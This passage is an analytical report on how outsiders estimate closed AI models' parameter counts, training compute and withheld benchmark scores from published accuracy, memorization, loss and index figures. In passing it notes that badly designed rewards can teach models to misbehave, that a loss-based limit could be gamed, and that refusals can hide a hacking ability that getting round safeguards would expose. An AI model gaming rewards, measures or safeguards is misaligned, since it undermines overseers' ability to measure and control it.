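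GPT-5.5 is also beyond the range where Li could check the method. It scored 82.6%, while the formula predicts about 75% for the largest open model in the fit, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Li had only two sizes of open model with a trillion or more parameters to fit that end of the line. Correcting for an error as large as Nemotron's would reduce the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 4.7 trillion parameters to about 670 billion. The evidence supports describing GPT-5.5 as a very large model, but not assigning it a specific parameter count.

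### Models that refuse to answer

Anthropic's Claude Opus models appear to shrink in the revised results. These are the scores for the versions that answer without reasoning first:

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion |

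Li doesn't believe that Anthropic made the models smaller. The later ones refuse to answer far more often, and a refusal earns no marks even if the model knows the answer. If Model M lost 10 points by refusing questions it could have answered, its estimated size would fall from one trillion parameters to about 235 billion.

The same thing seems to have happened with Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and refused 15% of the tier 5 questions, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and refused 85%. By Li's formula, that difference in accuracy makes the older model look 22 times as large.

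A penalty for wrong answers partly corrects for refusals, since it lowers the scores of models that guess and hardly affects those that refuse. So it raises the estimate for Opus 4.7 and lowers the one for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses. But a model may also refuse because it doesn't know the answer. Li acknowledges that the test can't distinguish these refusals from those where the model does know, and treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

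Reasoning before answering can distort a size estimate as much as refusals do. It raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, but by 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, enough to multiply its estimated size by about 12. The developer has published the model's real size, so observers can see this error, but they could miss the same error in a closed model.

### Completing famous texts

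Another method avoids most refusals by asking for a single word. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, so how much of them a model has memorized should depend mostly on its size.

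Nikolić used fragments of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, taken from 100 random positions in each text for each length. Nikolić gave the models each fragment with five prompts and counted it as correct if at least one of the five answers was right. Two numbers were recorded for each text and length: the accuracy, and the accuracy minus the model's average on four obscure texts, which adjusts for general skill at predicting words. This gives 444 numbers per model and takes 123,000 queries.

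To turn the 444 numbers into one, Nikolić used the first principal component, which is the weighted combination that varies most across the models. Nikolić calibrated the resulting score $z$ on 19 dense open models, with sizes in billions of parameters:

$$N = 41.18\,e^{0.62z}$$

Each extra point of $z$ multiplies the estimated size by 1.86. The fit had an R-squared of 0.95, and when Nikolić left out one model at a time, every prediction was within a factor of two. Nikolić therefore takes half the estimate as a lower bound.

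Nikolić also compares models in pairs, using the average difference between the two models' accuracies on each text. If neither model were better overall, each difference would be as likely to favour one model as the other. So the test flips the signs of the differences in many combinations and counts how often this produces a lead as large as the real one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, Nikolić treats the leading model as larger. On the dense models, about 90% of these decisions were correct. The lower bound on a closed model's size is the size of the largest dense model it beats, or half of its estimate from the formula if that is higher.

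Nikolić next tried both methods on 16 open mixture-of-experts models. The final bound was always below the model's true size, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of that size. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, the bound was only 111 billion.

The bounds aren't guaranteed to hold for other models. The formula estimated 302 billion parameters for WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion, although Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't look larger than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. The bound was below the true size only because the estimate was halved, to 151 billion.

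Among the 21 closed models, the bounds ranged from 2 billion parameters for GPT-5.4 nano to 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares some of these bounds with Li's estimates. Where Li reports a model's reasoning and non-reasoning versions separately, the table uses the non-reasoning version. The figures for Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 come from putting Li's accuracy scores into Li's formula.

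| Model | Nikolić's lower bound | Li's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405 billion | 49 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion | 28 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion |

Li's and Nikolić's results for Sonnet 4 conflict. Even the top of Li's 90% range would be only about 157 billion parameters, far below Nikolić's bound. Refusals probably explain the gap, which supports Li's suspicion that Sonnet 4 could answer many more questions than it does.

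The two methods also disagree about which models are larger. Li's estimate for GPT-4.1 is 1.7 times the one for Opus 4.6, while Nikolić's formula, before halving, gives Opus 4.6 seven times as many parameters as GPT-4.1. Li's scoring favours models that guess, as GPT-4.1 does. Nikolić's formula comes from dense models only, so it can badly underestimate a mixture-of-experts model, which GPT-4.1 may be. An observer therefore shouldn't rely on either ranking.

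Nikolić also notices that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion, and suggests that OpenAI has stopped making its models larger. The shared bound is weak evidence for this because the dense models come in only a few sizes. It means only that each OpenAI model beat the 111-billion-parameter dense model and none of the larger ones. The trillion-parameter MiMo-V2-Pro has the same bound.

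### Would published scores work as well?

Li and Nikolić each tested the models on questions they had chosen themselves. For someone who has only a published table of scores, the most promising score for estimating size is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI.

Li tested this idea on open models by collecting developers' published scores on four benchmarks. The table shows how well scores on each benchmark, and on Li's own test, fit the sizes of the same models.

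| Benchmark | Models | R-squared | R-squared of Li's test | Monthly gain at a given size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.904 | 0.991 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.705 | 0.886 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.689 | 0.900 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.520 | 0.903 | 1.99 points |

SimpleQA scores track model size much better than scores on the other benchmarks, and they barely change over time for models of a given size. But the R-squared of 0.904 comes from only ten models and, by a standard approximation, is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.98. Li reports how well the published scores fit known sizes, but doesn't test how accurately they would predict a new model's size.

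Differences between models other than size add more error to the estimate than faulty questions or the limited number of questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the questions have errors, but these affect every model, so fitting the line to models that took the same test corrects for much of the effect. If accuracy rose with size as it does in Li's test, the standard error of about two points on a 500-question benchmark would change the size estimate by about a third. That is much less than the factor of 3.2 that comes mostly from other differences between models.

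*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence that published factual scores are related to model size. On its benchmark of 6,000 questions across 42 topics, including law, medicine and software, the accuracy of open models clearly rose with their number of parameters. Artificial Analysis charts this relationship on its *All evaluations* page, and an observer could use the chart to estimate the size of a closed model that took the same test. The paper doesn't report how accurate such estimates would be.

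Their main score, the Omniscience Index, is a much worse guide to size. It is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it also depends on how often a model guesses. For example, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right, close to the best result. It gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or 49% of all questions, so its index was about −10. A developer that published only the index would reveal less about the model's size than one that published its accuracy.

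A benchmark's instructions also affect the estimate of a model's size. Jackson and colleagues told models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, and one model attempted only 42% of the questions. The prompt in Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a related benchmark, instead describes the task as "a guessing game, not a test" and asks for the model's best guess. This should reduce the effect of refusals, so those scores would probably give a better estimate. Mixing scores from the two kinds of test would make the estimate worse.

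A competitor could therefore estimate Model M's size from a published factual score, perhaps to within a factor of three or four. The estimate would help most if Model M were unreleased, because the competitor would have no price or speed to go by. The developer could make the size much harder to estimate by publishing only reasoning scores, but customers would then have no figure for how often the model gets facts right.

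## What do published training-loss figures tell competitors?

Only a developer can measure the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of its own base models, whereas anyone with an API account can run a factual benchmark. Developers use this figure to forecast how strong a model will be after further training, and until late 2026 they rarely shared it.

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, including one it had not released. Twelve days later Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with a curve that starts with Claude 1 and ends with three unreleased models.

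The table shows some of the values. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 values come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

| Company | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | About 0.91 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 |
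| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | 0.250 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 |

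### What competitors learned

OpenAI's figures show when its pretraining improved. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and says the new gains began with GPT-5.3.

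Anthropic's loss fell more steadily than OpenAI's. It dropped by 0.063 in the 37 months between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, or 0.020 a year. It then dropped by 0.025 in the seven months to the November internal model, or 0.043 a year, roughly double the earlier rate. About half of the second drop comes from the unreleased model, since Fable 5.2's loss is only 0.013 below Mythos Preview's. METR also found the acceleration less clear at Anthropic than at OpenAI, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

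Competitors also learned how far ahead the unreleased models were. In November, OpenAI's internal model had a loss 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is about ten weeks of progress at the 2026 rate. In August, an internal Anthropic model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. By November, Anthropic's best internal model was 0.012 below Fable 5.2, so a competitor who judged Anthropic's pretraining by its products would have underestimated it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan confirmed that the model with the lowest loss is the strongest one Anthropic uses internally.

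The figures also show how much of the past progress came after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also have the same loss, but their scores differ by 10.5 points. Most of these gains must have come from later training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

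Equal losses can also suggest that two models share a base model. OpenAI may have built o1 on the same base model as GPT-4o, since two separately trained models would seldom match to three decimal places. Equal losses are weaker evidence for Anthropic's models, because the company's whole curve covers a range of only 0.088, so two unrelated models from the same period could easily have the same loss.

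Some readers thought that little of this was new. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It was also widely known that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining in the two years before that. An observer could have guessed from this when the loss would start to fall faster. But gw made the connection after seeing the figures, which is much easier than making it beforehand, and the public remarks didn't indicate the size of the change.

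### Why the two curves can't be compared

Anthropic's loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732 don't show which company has the better model, because each company measured loss on its own private text and in its own units. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, readers can compare only the shapes of the curves. OpenAI used part of its own codebase, so if the developer of Model M measured a loss of 0.80 on its own code, it still wouldn't know whether it was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra or behind it.

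Percentage falls in loss can't be reliably compared between the two companies either. OpenAI's loss fell by 19% from GPT-4o to the unreleased model, and Anthropic's fell by the same percentage from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the November model. These falls would be comparable if the two loss scales differed only by a constant factor, as metres and feet do. But every text contains some unpredictable material, so part of the loss is unavoidable. A 19% fall is a bigger achievement when that part is larger, and nobody outside the companies knows how large it is in either test set.

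Comparisons within one company's curve can also be wrong, because log-perplexity is an average per token and companies change their tokenizers. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Dividing GPT-4's total loss by this smaller number of tokens would give 0.958 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's improvement on GPT-4 would then be 0.054, nine times the difference between the published figures, and the curve would flatten less.

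OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, which makes tiny differences unreliable. Suppose the set contains 100,000 tokens and o1's and o3's losses on a single token typically differ by 0.5. The standard error of the average difference would be about 0.0016, nearly as large as the 0.002 gap between the two models. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is far too large to be sampling error.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. He also objected that OpenAI had tested on code, since recent models train on more code than older ones did. Evidence from open models suggests that testing on code rather than other text doesn't matter much. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, adjusting for their different tokenizers. The three sets of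 losses were strongly correlated. However, Ivanov used public text, and one company's private codebase could behave differently.

### From loss to compute

A competitor might hope to work out how much computing OpenAI used. Loss tends to fall in a regular way as training compute grows, and a common formula for this is

$$L = E + A\,C^{-k}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. $E$ is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute because text is never perfectly predictable. Researchers estimate the constants $A$ and $k$ by training models of different sizes.

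Comparing two models removes $A$:

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1}=\left(\frac{L_1-E}{L_2-E}\right)^{1/k}$$

With GPT-4 at 0.91 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.76, the two models are 0.41 and 0.26 above the floor if $E$ is 0.5, a ratio of 1.577. If $k$ is 0.1, the compute ratio is 1.577 raised to the tenth power, so the newer model would have had 95 times as much compute. If the floor is 0.6 instead, the first ratio is 1.9375 and the newer model would have had 745 times as much compute.

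| Floor $E$ | $k=0.05$ | $k=0.1$ | $k=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 times | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 9,000 times | 95 times | 21 times |
| 0.6 | 556,000 times | 745 times | 82 times |

The published figures do little to narrow this range. The floor must be below 0.732, since OpenAI's internal model has reached that level, but a floor of 0.7 is still possible and would give a ratio of about 276,000 with $k=0.1$. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor as a difficulty with using loss to set limits.

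Comparisons between neighbouring models give steadier results. Going from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to the internal model's 0.732 takes 3.2 times the compute assuming a floor of 0.5, and 7.3 times assuming a floor of 0.6. A rival developer could also estimate the compute more accurately than a member of the public, because it has run its own scaling experiments and probably has a good idea of $k$. It could also use its own codebase to roughly estimate the floor.

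Publishing the compute used to reach each loss would reveal much more. Given both figures for three models trained by the same methods, a competitor could solve for all three constants and then calculate the compute of any later model from its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would presumably also be useful to OpenAI's competitors.

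### Effective compute

The formula assumes that both models were trained with the same methods. If OpenAI's methods improved in the meantime, the answer of 95, even if correct, is a ratio of effective compute, meaning how many times as much computing the old methods would have needed to reach the new loss. OpenAI could have reached that loss with 10 times as many operations and methods 9.5 times as efficient, rather than with 95 times as many operations and the old methods.

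A common outside guess is that GPT-4 was trained with $2\times10^{25}$ operations. Multiplying that by 745 gives $1.5\times10^{28}$, far more than anyone is likely to have used on one model by 2026. If the factor of 745 were correct, better methods would have to account for much of it, though the loss alone can't show how much.

The historical record doesn't settle it either. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which studied earlier models, estimated that better methods took somewhere between about 2 and 22 months to halve the compute needed for a given level of performance. Over the 44 months between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the slowest rate in that range would make methods 4 times as efficient, and the fastest about 4 million times. The paper also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better methods had. Kaplan now thinks that better methods have become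 the main source of progress, and that a model's loss is therefore a much better guide to its ability than its training compute.

### McCandlish's statement about compute

Anthropic soon disclosed a compute figure as well. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, another of its co-founders, wrote on X that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026 used under $10^{26}$ operations, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Many had used considerably less. He later clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning. The opening comment of the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) attributes the compute figure to Anthropic's release of its loss figures, but a reply links to McCandlish's post as the source.

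Vladimir Nesov, who had previously estimated the compute behind several Claude models, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Mythos and Fable could have used more than $10^{26}$ operations, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. The statement does imply that some Opus models used less than that, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, but Nesov's earlier estimate for the Opus 4 models was $3\times10^{26}$.

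Nesov then revised the estimated size of those models. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter:

$$C\approx 6\times\text{active parameters}\times\text{tokens}$$

The old estimate assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives 78 trillion tokens and $3.0\times10^{26}$ operations. The new one assumes 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 27 trillion tokens and $7.3\times10^{25}$ operations, well under McCandlish's limit.

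So one sentence from Anthropic led an outside observer to cut an estimate of its models' size by almost a third. The new figure may not be right, because a model with 350 billion active parameters and the old 120 tokens per parameter would need $8.8\times10^{25}$ operations, which is also under the limit. Nesov chose between such combinations partly by asking which would give Anthropic a believable profit at the prices it charges, which required further guesses about how efficiently its chips run.

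Nesov also took the loss curve's repeated small drops as a sign that Anthropic keeps training existing base models instead of always starting new ones, and the lower loss of Opus 5.5 as a sign of new methods that help about as much as tripling the compute. If Fable 5 took $3\times10^{26}$ operations, a company with those methods could match it with $10^{26}$. Nesov lowered the estimate for Anthropic's next large training run from $6\times10^{27}$ operations to $1.5\times10^{27}$. These are one commenter's guesses, but a rival with its own training data could make better ones from the same information.

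### Was the safety value worth the cost?

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not train models past a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Developers can't agree on a limit for a number they all keep secret, so one of them had to publish first. McCandlish disclosed compute for a similar reason. Some AI laws apply only to models above $10^{26}$ operations, and McCandlish argued that this threshold misses capable models and should be ten times lower.

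Larsen and colleagues think that a limit on loss would help, though less than some other ways of slowing AI development. They worry mainly that post-training could continue and that developers could game the measure. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would give zero probability to any token containing it, so its loss would be infinite, however capable it was. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones.

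Kaplan is more doubtful about limits on loss. A developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A limit could also stop the wrong models. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. And if developers couldn't improve pretraining, they would probably rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

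Ivanov's results support the objection that loss misses a great deal. Among the open models, Epoch index scores at a given loss rose about half as fast as the best models' scores did overall. If closed models behave the same way, freezing loss would at most halve the rate of progress, though that might still be worth doing.

Both companies accepted that disclosure harmed them commercially. Pachocki said so about the loss figures, and McCandlish about compute, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. These admissions aren't strong evidence that the harm was large, since a company looks more generous if it has given up something valuable.

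The most useful lesson for a competitor is probably that more pretraining still improves models. Raschka took OpenAI's curve as rare confirmation from a closed lab that pretraining had not reached a plateau. That would matter to a company deciding whether to spend its next billion dollars on a larger base model or on more reinforcement learning. But the curve doesn't show how OpenAI achieved the improvement, and 13 loss values aren't enough to train a better model. Information about unreleased models also goes out of date within months.

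OpenAI gave competitors information by publishing its curve, and it got some in return when Anthropic published its own. A developer that published nothing could see both curves, which is a reason for companies to disclose together. Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic, Google and the other leading labs to publish their figures.

The disclosures seem worthwhile to me on this evidence, because they gave the public a clear sign of faster progress and gave competitors only a rough idea of how it happened. They are still of little use for setting common limits, because no one can compare the two scales. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set. This test set would make a common limit possible and would also show every developer exactly where it ranked in pretraining.

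## Can a few published scores predict abilities that were not disclosed?

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most others, so an observer can use the scores a developer released to predict ones it didn't. If the developer of Model M published results for maths and coding but not for hacking, a rival or a regulator could still estimate the hacking score.

### Why scores move together

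In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) used public sources to build a table with a row for each of 84 models and a column for each of 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%) contain a score, because nobody runs every model on every test.

Most benchmarks correlate strongly with at least one other. The typical benchmark's highest correlation with another was 0.97, though some of these high correlations are flukes. A test of professional work and a test of web searching had a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had scores on both, and all five were among the strongest available.

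A factor is a hidden number for each model that affects many of its scores at once. With two factors, the predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\hat s_{mb}=\bar s_b+u_m v_b+w_m z_b$$

Here $\bar s_b$ is the benchmark's average score, $u_m$ and $w_m$ are the model's two factors, and $v_b$ and $z_b$ are how much the predicted score changes per unit of each factor. If the average is 60%, Model M's factors are 1.5 and −0.5, and the score changes by 10 and 8 percentage points per unit, the prediction is 60 + 15 − 4, or 71%.

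Factors explain most of the variation when predictions based on them account for most of the differences between models. In four parts of the table that had no gaps, two factors explained between 91% and 98% of the variation. One of those parts had only six models, and two factors will fit almost any six models well, so these percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Stronger evidence is that two factors also predicted hidden scores more accurately than one factor or several did.

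The first factor is general ability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates kinds of work, with coding and long documents at one end and web search and competition maths at the other.

### A prediction for Model M

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, gives the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

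When the test-taker's ability, $\theta$, equals the question's difficulty, $b$, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination, $a$, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that these parameters let hard and easy questions affect the ability estimate differently, whereas accuracy counts every question equally.

Suppose Model M gets 70% on a published benchmark whose questions all have a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 2. Then $2(\theta-2)=\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.847$, so its ability is 2.42. An undisclosed hacking test has the same discrimination but a difficulty of 3. The formula gives

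$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{2(3-2.42)}}\approx 24\%$$

The observer never ran the hacking test on Model M, but somebody must have run it on other models to find out how difficult it is. The prediction is also sensitive to the ability estimate. If that estimate is wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction, the hacking score could be anywhere from 17% to 32%.

An observer with per-question results can try to predict which other questions a model will get right. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated the abilities of 41 models from one maths benchmark, then predicted their results on individual questions from another maths benchmark. The average AUC was between 0.77 and 0.81, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hacking ability would presumably be harder to predict from maths results.

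### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Developers forecast a model's performance by training smaller versions of it and extending the trend, which is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that already existed. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks and reduced them to three factors, which explained about 97% of the variation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the factors to the score on a harder task:

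$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta_1S_1+\beta_2S_2+\beta_3S_3)}}$$

$S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are a model's three factors, and $\alpha$ and the $\beta$s come from the fit to other models. The method works on confidential models because it doesn't require knowing how much computing went into them.

The work also suggests that scores rise together because more training improves most skills at once. Within each model family, the first factor rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R-squared above 0.9, though families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability.

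To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. They included tasks that other researchers had called emergent, meaning that models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly at a certain size. On these tasks, such as unscrambling words, predictions based on the factors had much smaller errors than those based on training compute. The team also published its formulas, which remained accurate for models released later.

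Their best-known result is a prediction of GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents, using only results from much weaker models. The evidence is thin because the predictions were checked against only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one test and only GPT-4 on the other.

The method is less accurate when many scores are missing from the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied it to their own table, which has many gaps. The median error on hidden scores was 5.94 percentage points when they used the eight most common benchmarks, and 12.17 points when they first filled in the whole table.

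### Filling in the missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's own method, BenchPress, predicts a score from the model's average and the benchmark's average, plus a two-factor correction. When they hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from all the remaining scores, the median error was 4.63 points. Guessing each benchmark's average gave an error of about 10 points, and adjusting that guess for the model's overall strength reduced it to about 8. Most of the improvement therefore came from information beyond each model's overall strength.

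For 27 newly released models, using only older models for comparison, the paper also reports a median error of 4.83 points after seeing five of the new model's scores and 2.57 after seeing ten. These figures are easy to misread because they count the scores already seen as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so after ten were seen, nearly half of its errors were automatically zero, and its reported median error was 0.5. The 4.63 figure counts only hidden scores, so it is a better guide to what an observer could achieve.

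An observer could also ask a language model to estimate an undisclosed score. Given the scores of five similar models, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.50 points with the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 points without them. The names may have helped it recall published results, which would be no use for an unpublished score.

A bigger problem with using any of these figures for undisclosed abilities is that the tests hid only scores that somebody had chosen to publish. Developers may leave out results because they are embarrassing or alarming, and those are the scores most likely to differ from the prediction. If Model M's developer withheld its hacking score because it was unexpectedly high, an observer who trusted the usual error of under five points would badly underestimate the model's hacking ability.

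### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It gives each model one ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models' scores on the index can be compared even if the models were never tested on the same benchmark.

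The index fits its own data fairly well, with an average R-squared of 0.81 on benchmarks that have more than 40 scores, but this doesn't test prediction because the same scores went into the fit. To test prediction, Ho and colleagues used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. They fitted a line on about 60% of METR's models and got an R-squared of 0.85 on the rest. Using only GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, instead of the index gave an R-squared of 0.75.

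On the fitted line, the time horizon grows by a factor of 40 for each unit of ability. GPT-5's ability was 0.14 units above o3's, which implies a time horizon about 1.7 times as long. Small errors in estimating ability therefore lead to large errors in the predicted length of task a model can handle.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a sign of faster progress?

In April 2026, outsiders used index scores to argue that Anthropic's development had sped up. Anthropic had calculated the scores for its own models and plotted them in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report published with the model. The scores of its earlier models lay close to a straight line, and Mythos Preview's score was well above it.

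Anthropic also published the slopes. If the trend changed at Claude Opus 4.5, progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changed one model later, at Opus 4.6, progress sped up from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The estimated speed-up depends mostly on where the trend is assumed to change, because there was so little data after that point.

One outside analysis estimated the values from the chart, putting Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. At the old rate, that eight-point gain would have taken six months, but Anthropic announced the two models two months apart. The analysis then multiplied those two months by the 4.28 figure to get 8.6 months of normal progress. Assuming that time horizons had been doubling every three months, it predicted a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, up from about 12 hours for Opus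 4.6.

The two calculations are inconsistent. A rate of 67.4 points a year would produce a gain of 11 points between the announcements, not eight. Using the eight-point gain would have given a prediction of about 49 hours instead of 87. The analysis includes a caveat that its reading of the chart might be inaccurate.

Others disputed whether the jump was real. Anthropic had used internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores weren't comparable with Epoch AI's, and it might have optimised its models for its own tests. The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale with Claude's help and found a smaller jump, though at least one of the converted scores didn't match Epoch's. Index scores are also imprecise. Epoch's confidence interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 149 to 157, which is as wide as the jump.

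People also disagreed about the cause. Some readers feared that AI had begun to speed up its own development, but Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and gave further details only to outside reviewers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suspected that the cause was larger or better pretraining. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend line.

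Statistical tests for a change in the pace of progress often raise false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran their acceleration detector on simulated data with steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published the same month as the Mythos scores, found faster progress on three of four measures, but linked it to the reasoning models that began to appear in 2024.

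The scores were good evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually strong for an Anthropic model, but one model can't establish a trend, so they were poor evidence of a lasting change in pace. Anthropic's loss figures later somewhat supported the idea that its pretraining had sped up, but nobody could have known that in April.

### Where the predictions fail

A developer can train a model to be better at some things than its general ability suggests. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images. Hacking ability seems to vary in a similar way. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, is near one end of the second factor, with competition maths and web search. Two models with the same general ability could therefore have quite different CyberGym scores.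 A single overall index can't show this difference. *Certifiable Evaluation* also proves that a benchmark with fewer tasks than there are factors can't guarantee anything useful about performance on new tasks.

Developers can also remove an ability on purpose. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a method called unlearning, which reduced models' scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, while largely preserving their general abilities. A prediction of the WMDP score based on the general scores would have been too high. Even an accurate prediction might not show what a model could help someone do in a laboratory, since, according to the paper, written tests may not predict practical performance.

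Refusals can hide an ability just as they hide knowledge of facts. If the public version of Model M refused every hacking task, it would score zero, though someone who got round the safeguards could still use the ability. Some benchmarks, however, reward refusals. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits the item response formula to eight safety benchmarks and counts as correct whatever response each benchmark rewards, so high "ability" can mean caution on one test and skill on another.

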